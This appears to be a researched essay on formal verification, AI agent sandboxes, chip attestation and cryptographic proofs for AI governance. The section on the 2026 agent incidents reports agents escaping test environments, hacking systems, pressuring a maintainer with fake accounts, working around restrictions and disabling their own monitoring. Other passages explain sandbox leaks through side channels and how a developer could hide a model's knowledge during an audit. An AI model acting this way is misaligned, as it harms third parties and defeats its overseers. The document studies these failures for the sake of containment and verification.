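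The largest effort so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem. Many open-source projects already have fuzz tests, which watch for crashes on generated inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned such tests into proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, every input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Fuzzing could not establish this, because there are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of ten bytes alone.

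The project took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a typical program as having 18,000 processor instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. While looking for proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The method also avoids much of the difficulty of writing a specification, because the libraries' fuzz tests already defined what to check and there is little to dispute about "does not crash".

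The guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use. Compiling the same library for an Intel or AMD processor produces a different program, which has no proof. Those processors use the x86 instruction set, which is harder to model, and progress on it is more recent. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes what he believes is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux process on x86 from start to finish.

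Proofs don't have to make software slow, either. con-leche, the verified proof checker from the previous section, executes 31% fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel when rechecking Lean's main library, according to de Moura.

### Hardening the world's software

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the year's count of software vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited has risen with the total. Flaws are also being found faster than they are fixed. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws discovered by AI, maintainers had marked 217 as fixed, while another 4,866 were still listed as reported, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity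 Magazine, 2026).

Searching a program for bugs never shows how many remain, but a proof rules out one class of them, at least until somebody changes the code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to errors in handling memory, the class that Claude's proofs exclude. That figure is probably too high for software in general, since many programs are written in languages that prevent most such errors. Even half that share would justify a large effort to prove software free of them, starting with the libraries that millions of other programs include.

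The other vulnerabilities are harder because each program needs its own specification. Consider a hospital website that lets any logged-in patient read any other patient's records. This is a bug only because it breaks a rule about who may read what, which perhaps nobody wrote down. The website doesn't crash or misuse memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It reports that the simplest of four ways of finding them with language models worked best. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise one of the company's programs and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but point out that it doesn't establish that the program is correct. Such a search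 is still worth running, since it takes little effort and each bug is real whether or not the formalisation was faithful.

Proofs also don't protect a computer whose owner never installs the update. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The obstacle for those victims was poor upkeep, which proofs don't fix. Proofs might still help overworked maintainers. An AI system could submit a repair with a proof that the new version behaves exactly like the old one on every input that did not cause an error, which would leave the maintainer much less to review.

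Attackers can use this method too, because a failed proof can lead them to a bug as easily as it leads a defender. Defenders have some advantage for now. When Kan and colleagues compared models, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 could prove 40 short lemmas but often failed on proofs of more than about fifty lines, which Claude handled reliably. But defenders must also get the repair installed, and a single unrepaired machine is enough for an attacker. Proving widely used libraries secure and repairing them before the open models catch up would reduce a risk that already exists, and the libraries' maintainers have a reason to cooperate.

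Better software would also protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. It is impossible to prove that the weights have no influence outside the server, because every answer the model gives depends on them. It is easier to state a limit on how much data leaves, such as that the server sends out at most N bytes a day. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, sends 40 kilobytes a second. If every byte of that output were stolen weights, the theft would take about 290 days.

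The program that enforces the limit could be small, like the component that checked the helicopter's commands, which would make it a good target for proof. The limit must cover all the servers together, or 290 of them could each leak a different piece of the weights and finish in a day. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, or a competitor from training a new model on the model's answers, which can copy many of its abilities without copying any weights.

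### A sandbox for an AI agent

A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program inside it can affect. To state this exactly for an AI agent, treat the computer as a machine that changes state with each action, whether the agent or somebody else takes it. For a sequence of actions α, let run(α) be the state in which the machine ends up, and let view(s) be everything that the outside world can observe in state s. Let α∖agent be the same sequence with the agent's actions deleted. Non-interference holds if, for every α,

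view(run(α)) = view(run(α∖agent))

In words, outsiders see exactly what they would have seen if the agent had done nothing.

Refinement does not automatically preserve non-interference. Suppose a specification allows a program to output either 0 or 1. A program that outputs one bit of a secret satisfies it, because both outputs are allowed. Non-interference is a property of pairs of runs, so a specification that leaves such choices open must separately forbid them from depending on secrets.

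A larger problem is that an agent in a sandbox with this property is useless, because its owner can never learn what it did. Even Arbital's theorem-proving box lacks this property, because it outputs a digit that depends on whether the agent found a proof.

The usual repair allows one way out, through a gate that inspects each message. Let released(α) be the messages that the gate lets through, with their places in the sequence. The new requirement compares any two sequences α and β in which the outside world takes the same actions:

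if released(α) = released(β), then view(run(α)) = view(run(β))

The agent can now influence the world only through messages that the gate has released. seL4's developers proved a property of this kind, intransitive non-interference, which means that information flows only along routes specified in a policy. This theorem is valuable for containment because it reduces the question of what the agent can do to what the gate lets through.

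Many rules for the gate are easy to formalise, such as releasing only single digits, at most a kilobyte an hour, or only changes to the files in one folder. A program can check these rules by inspecting the messages. But whether a message is harmful depends on what happens after it leaves. The same sentence about a drug dose may help one patient and kill another, so "harmless text" can't be defined by the text alone.

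Programs are somewhat easier than text, because their behaviour has an exact meaning. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A gate can avoid this problem by rejecting any program that comes without a proof. If the agent's job is to make an existing program faster, for example, it must submit a formal proof that the new version always gives the same output as the old one. The gate then only has to check the proof, and a valid proof rules out most ways of hiding something harmful in the code. This works because "the same output as before" completely specifies what the user wants, but a user who asks for a new program has no old version to compare it with.

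A sandbox whose gate has been proved secure suits narrow jobs, such as proving theorems or speeding up verified code. But most companies want agents that browse websites, send emails and write new software. These agents' dangerous actions pass through the gate in the same form as their useful ones.

### Leaks that the model leaves out

The theorem also depends on the definition of view. If view covers the contents of memory but not the time operations take, the sandbox can satisfy the formula and still leak. Two programs that share a processor usually share a cache, a small store of recently used data. When one fills the cache, the other slows down and can learn something about the first by measuring the delay. This is a side channel, a route by which information leaks through effects that the specification omits.

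seL4's confidentiality proof covers information that passes through the kernel's own stored data, but not information that passes through timing. The developers acknowledge that their model of the hardware does not include every channel. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes an attempt to prove that no information leaks through the timing effects of caches and similar parts. The proof relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, a list of promises about what the processor does. No prover can make a manufacturer keep them. The missing result is therefore partly an engineering job for chip designers, and only they can say whether an existing processor would qualify.

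Side channels are a greater threat to secrets than to containment. An outsider who measures timing may recover a key or learn something about a model. An agent that leaks a signal through timing affects the outside world only if someone there detects the signal and acts on it. seL4's integrity proof, which shows that a component can't change what it shouldn't, doesn't need the assumption about side channels. It still assumes that the hardware works, including any AI chips with direct access to memory.

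### The agent incidents of 2026

Several AI agents affected real systems in 2026 without their operators intending it, some after escaping isolation. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A sandbox proved secure could have helped in these cases, but only if the proof covered the faulty software. A proof about the kernel, for example, would not cover a fault in a separate service that the sandbox trusted.

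In other cases the agent was not isolated in the first place. In July the UK AI Security Institute ran a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the test ran with internet access on. The agent used this connection, which the testers had left open, so a theorem about the sandbox would have listed it as a permitted route.

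Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a measure that required no formal proof.

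A third group of agents had permissions that were too wide. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The missing rule, that no action by the agent changes the monitor or what it records, is easy to formalise, unlike "harmless". It is the kind of integrity property that seL4 enforces. But somebody would first have had to put the rule in the policy, and ordinary access controls might well have been enough to enforce it then. The proof would protect against an agent able to find a bug in those controls.

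Proving the attacked software secure might also have prevented some of the damage. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). A verified portal could have blocked the agent regardless of what the agent's operator had allowed, and would have blocked a human intruder in the same way.

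Judging by this record, a proved sandbox would have changed fewer of the 2026 incidents than two cheaper measures: switching off connections that a test did not need and denying agents control over their own monitoring. A proof will probably matter more once operators have taken those measures, because an agent trying to get out will then have to find a flaw in the isolation itself, and AI systems are quickly getting better at finding flaws. A laboratory that plans to test much more capable agents has good reason to commission the proof now, beginning with the kernel, the gate and the drivers for its AI chips.

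## Chips that can prove what they are running

A laboratory that verifies its own sandbox knows which software it installed, but a customer, a regulator or a rival government has only the laboratory's word for it. Attestation, a signed message from a device that identifies the software it is running, could give them evidence. If they can trust the message, they can confirm that the device is running the program a proof covers, and so rely on the proof.

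### From a secret key to a signed reply

Attestation usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), such an environment can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its customers compute. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the version in AMD's server processors. A typical check has five steps:

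1. In the factory, AMD sets tiny fuses in the chip. A small security processor on the chip derives a secret signing key from them, and AMD certifies the matching public key.
2. When the software starts, the security processor computes its fingerprint, a 384-bit number that would almost certainly be different if anyone had changed a single bit.
3. The verifier, who may be on another continent, sends a random number called a challenge.
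4. The security processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the challenge.
5. The verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificate, confirms that the challenge is the one just sent, and compares the fingerprint with that of the expected software.

Without the challenge, an owner could record one good report and replay it for years.

The fingerprint identifies the software but is not evidence of its quality. Asad and colleagues point out that the chip will report a backdoored program's fingerprint with no sign that anything is wrong. The verifier therefore needs a list of acceptable fingerprints, and a formal proof would be a good reason to add a program to it. The proof has to cover the exact file that the chip measures, so Claude's no-crash proofs for RISC-V programs would not apply to an AMD server.

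### The theorem and its assumptions

Let m be a fingerprint, n the challenge and σ the signature in the reply. The theorem a verifier would want is:

if σ is a valid signature on (m, n) under a certified key, then a genuine device ran software with fingerprint m and signed n

The verifier has just chosen n, so the signature must be recent. The theorem depends on four assumptions, and formal proof can only partly support each of them.

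| Assumption | What a proof can cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has extracted the key | The firmware never reveals the key, whatever commands it receives | Whether someone can read out the key with laboratory equipment |
| The maker is honest | The published design contains no hidden commands | Whether the maker kept copies of keys or certified fake devices |
| The chip matches its design | The circuit design meets its specification | What the factory made, and what happened to the chip in transit |
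| The signature scheme holds | Forging a signature would mean solving a particular mathematical problem | Whether that problem is really hard |

Some of what can be proved about these chips has already been proved. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites a 2021 formal verification of Intel's attestation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on some of the small processors inside its AI chips. AI provers could probably do much of the rest, since firmware and circuit designs, like ordinary programs, have exact meanings.

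### Attacks for less than $1,000

In 2025 researchers twice extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with equipment that cost under $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the WireTap attack, which became public in September, took less than 45 minutes to obtain a key from an older type of server. Intel's verification software accepted reports forged with the key. TEE.fail followed a month later and worked on newer machines that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date.

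Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand parts. With a stolen key, they could sign a report for any software on a machine with no protection. They also extracted secret keys from a program inside AMD's protected environment.

They then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from one computer as if it belonged to another, and passed Nvidia's check while running AI software without protection. A genuine device had signed the report, so the theorem above still held for Nvidia's chip, but it doesn't guarantee that the device that signed the report is the one doing the work. A faithful statement would tie the report to the machine that handles the data. For example, the signed report could include an encryption key that only the attested software holds.

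Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope, and Asad and colleagues think the recent attacks confirm that they should be. This is reasonable in the cloud, where the customer distrusts the provider's software but relies on the provider to guard the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. Under an agreement about AI, though, the party under suspicion owns the building and employs the guards.

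Trying to prove the chips secure could have exposed the weakness behind TEE.fail, because the weakness was in their design, not their manufacture. Intel gave up the better protection of its earlier PC version so that the server version could encrypt a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Anyone who had tried to prove the server version secure against an attacker watching the memory would have failed, and that failure might have prompted a different design before the chips were sold. Intel has indicated that no software update can repair the chips now in use.

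Keys can also leak without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP chips derive their attestation keys. The attackers had to run their own code in the security processor's firmware, and verified firmware might well have stopped them.

### FlexHEG

Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a hardware design for cases where a chip's owner may want to cheat. The British research agency ARIA commissioned their work. A guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip and checks that the chip's work follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The guarantee processor can be small and slow compared with the AI chip, so its designers can publish its whole design for others to audit.

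In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so nobody has to trust the AI chip itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest building this into the network card, a part that some companies already replace with their own. The guarantee processor could also repeat a small sample of the AI chip's calculations. They would like it to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The guarantee processor's output can be just a signed certificate that the rule was met, so the developer's data and model never leave the device.

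The rules can change, because nobody knows in 2026 what an agreement will need to forbid in 2030. The guarantee processor accepts a new set of rules only if enough named parties have approved it. With n parties and a threshold of k, the specification is:

if the device adopts rules r, then at least k of the n parties signed r

This is easy to formalise and probably easy to prove, but it may not be faithful. Petrie and Aarne allow updates that change how the device accepts later updates. Suppose four of five governments must approve each change. Four of them could approve an update that lets any one of them act alone, and every later change would still satisfy the rules in force. To protect the fifth government from this, the specification needs an invariant that no update can remove, such as a minimum number of approvals.

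### Counting operations across many chips

The obvious rule to enforce is a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

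A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 317 years to reach the EU's threshold, while 10,000 such chips would take less than 12 days. The count therefore has to cover many chips, and passing on running totals doesn't work because the same work can be counted twice. Suppose chip A does 4 units of work on a model and sends copies to chips B and C. Each adds 1 unit, and chip D does 1 more unit to combine their results. B and C would each report a total of 5, and D would report 11, although the four chips did only 7 units of work.

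Ansari credits FlexHEG with the ability to prevent such double counting. One way to do it is for each guarantee processor to sign a receipt for every job, stating the work done and listing the receipts for the results it used. Let A(M) be the set of all receipts that lead to model M, and w(j) the work on receipt j. Then the total is

C(M) = Σ w(j), summed over all j in A(M)

A set contains each receipt only once, so A's 4 units count once and the total is 7. The device must also refuse any data that arrives without a receipt, or treat it as suspect. Otherwise a developer could bring in a half-trained model and describe it as random numbers. With that condition, one could try to prove that C(M) is never less than the work that went into M on chips with a working guarantee processor. Work on undeclared chips would not be counted.

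A correct count of operations may still be a poor measure of danger. Better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, and developers can train a small model on a large one's answers. Lawmakers would have to keep revising the threshold, and they couldn't derive the right value from a proof.

The hardware is also at an early stage. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. He judges that tamper-resistant counting still needs research and development. A FlexHEG prototype exists, but it relies on power measurements.

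### Making tampering visible

Nobody has shown that an enclosure can withstand a determined government. IBM and Private Machines sell small security devices with the top rating under FIPS-140, an American standard. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, though researchers broke an older IBM one. Petrie and Aarne think it is unclear how well the devices would resist an attack by a state. An enclosure for AI chips must also let out far more heat than these devices do.

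Ansari argues for a more modest standard, tamper evidence, which allows that tampering is possible but requires that it leave signs an inspector can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on this approach to monitor nuclear material. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and tampers with 1,000 of them to train a forbidden model. Inspectors open 300 chips at random. If tampering always leaves such signs, the chance that they miss every altered chip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They would almost certainly miss a single altered chip, but one chip is not enough to train a frontier model.

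If every chip has its own key and the verifier expects a separate report from each registered chip, a country that steals one key can forge reports for only that chip. It would need 1,000 keys to hide the work of 1,000 chips, so a single stolen key would not undermine this calculation.

Software attacks are more dangerous than physical ones because an attacker might repeat one on every chip in a data centre without leaving a visible mark. Verified firmware is therefore especially valuable to inspectors. If a proof rules out such attacks, cheating on a large scale requires physically tampering with many chips, which seals, cameras and random checks have a good chance of catching.

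Tamper evidence works for checking claims about what chips have done, but it can't stop a government that abandons an agreement from openly breaking the seals and continuing to use the chips. To enforce promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if it detects tampering. A false alarm would destroy expensive hardware.

### What a proof would change between rival states

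Governments have reasons to suspect one another's designs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. They suggest that the designers justify every choice to all parties in a joint review, or that the parties create a completely new design together.

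A formal proof could replace much of that review. Each government could check the proof with its own software on its own computers, so it wouldn't matter if an American company's AI had written it. The governments would still have to agree on the specification, but that should be far shorter than the design.

They would also need to know that the chips match the design the proof covers. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the published plans. Aarne and Petrie describe another option, in which each of two blocs makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification and the device locks if the outputs differ. A prover could show that the two designs are equivalent. A backdoor in only one processor would then not be enough to falsify a certificate. But either bloc could stop the other's chips by building a processor that gives a different output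 on command. Three processors with a majority vote would reduce this danger, if the blocs could find a third maker they both trusted.

Aarne and Petrie expect the logic and firmware to suit formal verification much better than the physical defences do. A full formal solution would therefore settle the dispute about hidden flaws in the design, but governments would still need factory inspections, seals and a register of chips. That is a great deal of work, though rival states have decades of experience with similar work in arms control. The proof would mainly help governments that already wanted an agreement but could not accept each other's engineering.

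### Surveillance and remote shutdown

A chip's owner may fear that the guarantee processor will leak secrets to a rival. A specification can address this with a version of non-interference, which requires that outsiders be unable to tell apart two jobs that produce the same certificate. Timing and power use are the difficult part, as they are for sandboxes. For example, a rival could learn something about a job from how long its certificate takes to arrive.

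Remote shutdown is a harder objection to answer. Nvidia has publicly said its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Enforcement requires an off switch, though reporting on past use does not. Under one proposal, chips would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their permission. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one bloc might use deliberate flaws in such a mechanism to restrict the other's chips. A proof could show that a chip stops only when k of n parties refuse to renew its permission, but this would not reassure a government that expected the other parties to act together against it.

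### The chips already in use

A new hardware feature doesn't change the chips that data centres have already installed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading designs. The old chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

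AI systems could speed up the design and the proofs, but replacing existing hardware would still take years. Adding a separate guarantee processor to existing machines would be faster, though an owner could more easily disconnect it. New firmware might be faster still, but it would need the manufacturer's signature, and outsiders would find it hard to audit on a chip whose design is secret.

Demand for these chips would have to come mainly from governments, because developers have little reason to buy a chip that reports on them. Cloud customers pay for trusted execution environments, but they want privacy, which doesn't require anyone to count operations. Petrie and Aarne guess that an acceptable extra cost is 1 to 2% in ordinary conditions, 5% if regulations require the feature and 20% if leaders strongly support it.

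### Export controls come first

The US government's immediate worry is smuggling, and the Chip Security Act would address it by requiring proof of where exported AI chips are. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, published in August 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips before export, starting no later than a year after the Act became law. Acceptable methods would include site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and a signal exchanged with a trusted server.

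The signal method can use attestation, with a server sending the chip a challenge and timing the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), which supports the Act, reports that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. However, the timing locates the signing key rather than the chip, so a smuggler who had extracted the key could leave it on a computer near the server and ship the chip abroad.

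The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

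The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds to the fear of kill switches by saying that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require them or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. This answers the objection to the Act, but not the same objection to the FlexHEG designs that disable chips on purpose.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Act would go into a package of changes to the Senate's annual defence bill. In mid-November the Act was still one of three chip bills under consideration there, according to Newsroom America.

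On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. It gives Nvidia and its customers practice in checking large numbers of chips remotely, which any later agreement would need, but it does not record what the chips are computing.

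## Cryptographic proofs about AI training and use

Attestation requires trusting the company that made the chip. Cryptography can remove the need for that trust. The developer attaches a proof to the result of a computation, and an inspector checks the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the model or its training data.

### Claims about secret data

An inspector might want evidence that a particular model gave a particular answer, that the model came from a training run the developer declared, or that the run used no more than an agreed number of operations. The weights, data and training code are usually secret, so the developer first publishes a commitment to them, a short fingerprint that ties the developer to those exact versions without revealing them.

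The usual construction is a Merkle tree. The developer cuts the data into blocks and computes a fingerprint of each block, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one is left. The developer publishes this last fingerprint as the commitment. To later reveal one block out of a billion, the developer shows that block and 30 fingerprints, one from each level of the tree below the top. The inspector uses them to recompute the top fingerprint and checks that it matches the commitment.

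Suppose c is the commitment to a model's weights. The claim that the model answered question x with y is then:

there are weights W that match c, and running the model with W on x gives y

For a training run, the developer commits in advance to a procedure s, a dataset D and starting weights W₀. If h is that commitment, the claim is:

there are s, D and W₀ that match h, and running s on D from W₀ gives weights that match c

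A limit on computing adds the condition that s performs at most L operations.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A developer can always prove a true claim, and has only a negligible chance of passing off a false one if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Such a proof covers one computation that has already taken place, whereas the Lean proofs in earlier sections cover every possible input.

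### Checking a matrix product

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A times B is C:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
```

The bottom right entry should be 50, so C is wrong. An inspector could find the error by repeating the whole multiplication, but a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s is cheaper. The inspector picks a random column of numbers r, say (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

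Br = (5×1 + 6×2, 7×1 + 8×2) = (17, 23)

A(Br) = (1×17 + 2×23, 3×17 + 4×23) = (63, 143)

Cr = (19×1 + 22×2, 43×1 + 51×2) = (63, 145)

The two results would be equal if C were the product, so the inspector rejects C. An unlucky choice of r can miss the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), because the zero removes the column with the mistake. Proof systems make this very rare by doing all arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime p. For any wrong C, some entry of r has only one value that hides the error once the other entries are fixed. If each entry is equally likely to be any of p values, the check misses the error with probability at most 1/p, which is one in two billion for a commonly used prime.

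Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while checking the result with Freivalds' algorithm takes 3n². When n is 16,384, a size found in large language models, that is 4.4 trillion multiplications compared with 0.8 billion.

An inspector who may not see the matrices can't do this arithmetic, so the developer does it and proves the result with a method called sumcheck. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms, and so is a random combination of all the entries. Label the terms with strings of k binary digits and write the claim as

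S = the sum of g(x₁, …, xₖ) over all choices of 0 and 1 for each x

where g is a polynomial. In the first round the developer sends a polynomial q(t), which should equal the same sum with x₁ replaced by t. The inspector checks that q(0) + q(1) = S, picks a random value of t, and asks the developer to show that the remaining sum equals q(t). If S is false, an honest q would fail the check, so the developer must send a false one. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the false q almost certainly leaves the developer with another false claim in the next round. Each round removes one variable. After 14 rounds, a sum of 16,384 terms has shrunk to a single value, which the inspector checks against the commitments. Random masks keep the exchanged polynomials from leaking the weights.

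To cover a whole network, the developer starts at the last layer and works backwards. Each round of proofs turns a claim about a layer's output into a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output. The final claim is about the network's input, the original question, which the inspector already knows. Some steps between the matrix products, such as taking exponentials, are awkward to write as polynomials. For those, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

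### What proofs of inference cost

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the computational overhead of these systems. zkLLM, a well-known system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a Llama model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Generating an answer normally takes another pass for every new token, so proving a long answer this way would take far longer. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM themselves on a smaller model, proving one layer took 249 to 341 times as long as running it.

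Generating proofs has since become faster. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one newer H100 chip. That is about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM, on a model more than twice the size. At this speed, customers who suspect that a provider is secretly serving them a cheaper model could soon ask for a proof.

The claim to be proved would have to be worded carefully. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider commits to a network with the advertised design and number of weights, but picks weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is valid, but the formal statement it proves doesn't capture what the customer wanted.

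Software errors can also defeat a sound protocol. Xia and colleagues tested a rewritten version of zkLLM and found that a proof still passed after they changed only the weights, because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim. A formal proof that the checking program follows the protocol should expose this kind of mistake, and AI systems can probably write such a proof now.

### Proving how a model was trained, or only how it scores

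Each training step runs the network forwards, works backwards to find how every weight should change (backpropagation), and then updates the weights. A proof has to cover all of this. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each step for an image network with only 10 million weights. Xia and colleagues found that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning, on a model with 7 billion weights, took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself.

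*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites an estimate by researchers at the policy institute RAND that the overhead for frontier training would be about 500,000-fold. At that rate, a developer would spend $500,000 on proofs for every dollar spent on training.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving only how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the developer commits first, it can't adjust the model to suit the questions. For a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of test material, they estimate a proving time of 131 seconds by adding up the times of separately measured operations. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training took.

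Such a proof gives no information about the training data or the amount of computing. It could support a rule against selling models that score above some level on a test of dangerous knowledge. But a developer who knew the subject of the test could train the model to answer such questions badly, commit to that version, and restore the knowledge after the audit. The inspector would therefore also need proofs that the model in use is the one tested.

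*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge system can cover every computation that depends on outside answers, such as human judgements, laboratory results or web pages. The theorem applies in a standard idealised setting, and it holds even if the prover and verifier may run for much longer than the original computation. The paper also shows that this limit can be avoided if whoever supplies an answer signs it. A developer who trains a model on human ratings would therefore need raters to sign each rating with keys the developer doesn't hold.

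### How a blueprint reaches single-digit overhead

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design that they estimate would slow the training of a large model by a single-digit percentage. They think a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. It would work like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the procedure, the data and the starting weights.
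2. At every step, the developer's chips record fingerprints of six intermediate results from each layer.
3. A device belonging to the inspector takes fingerprints of the data that passes between servers, so that the developer can't invent a run that never happened.
4. Once the records are final, the inspector reveals a random selection of steps and of individual numbers within them.
5. The developer repeats the selected steps and proves in zero knowledge that the selected numbers are correct and match the fingerprints.

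The training procedure itself stays secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training normally reveal this procedure, even though it is often a trade secret.

Most of the saving comes from proving only a small part of the computation. If 1% of the numbers in a matrix are wrong and the inspector checks 4,605 at random, the chance of missing every error is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. This sampling makes the proof of one step roughly 100,000 times cheaper. Even so, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. Their plan includes only ten such proofs in a run of 100,000 steps, along with thousands of smaller ones. Together, the proofs would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

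The overhead figure mostly reflects slower training. Making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable adds 1.6 to 8.2%, and computing the fingerprints adds an estimated 0.5 to 1.5%. The total is about 2 to 10%, slightly above single digits at the top of the range. In tests using eight chips and a model with 7 billion weights, the measured overhead from repeatability rose from 1.6% to 8.2% as the training texts grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. Longer texts could push it higher.

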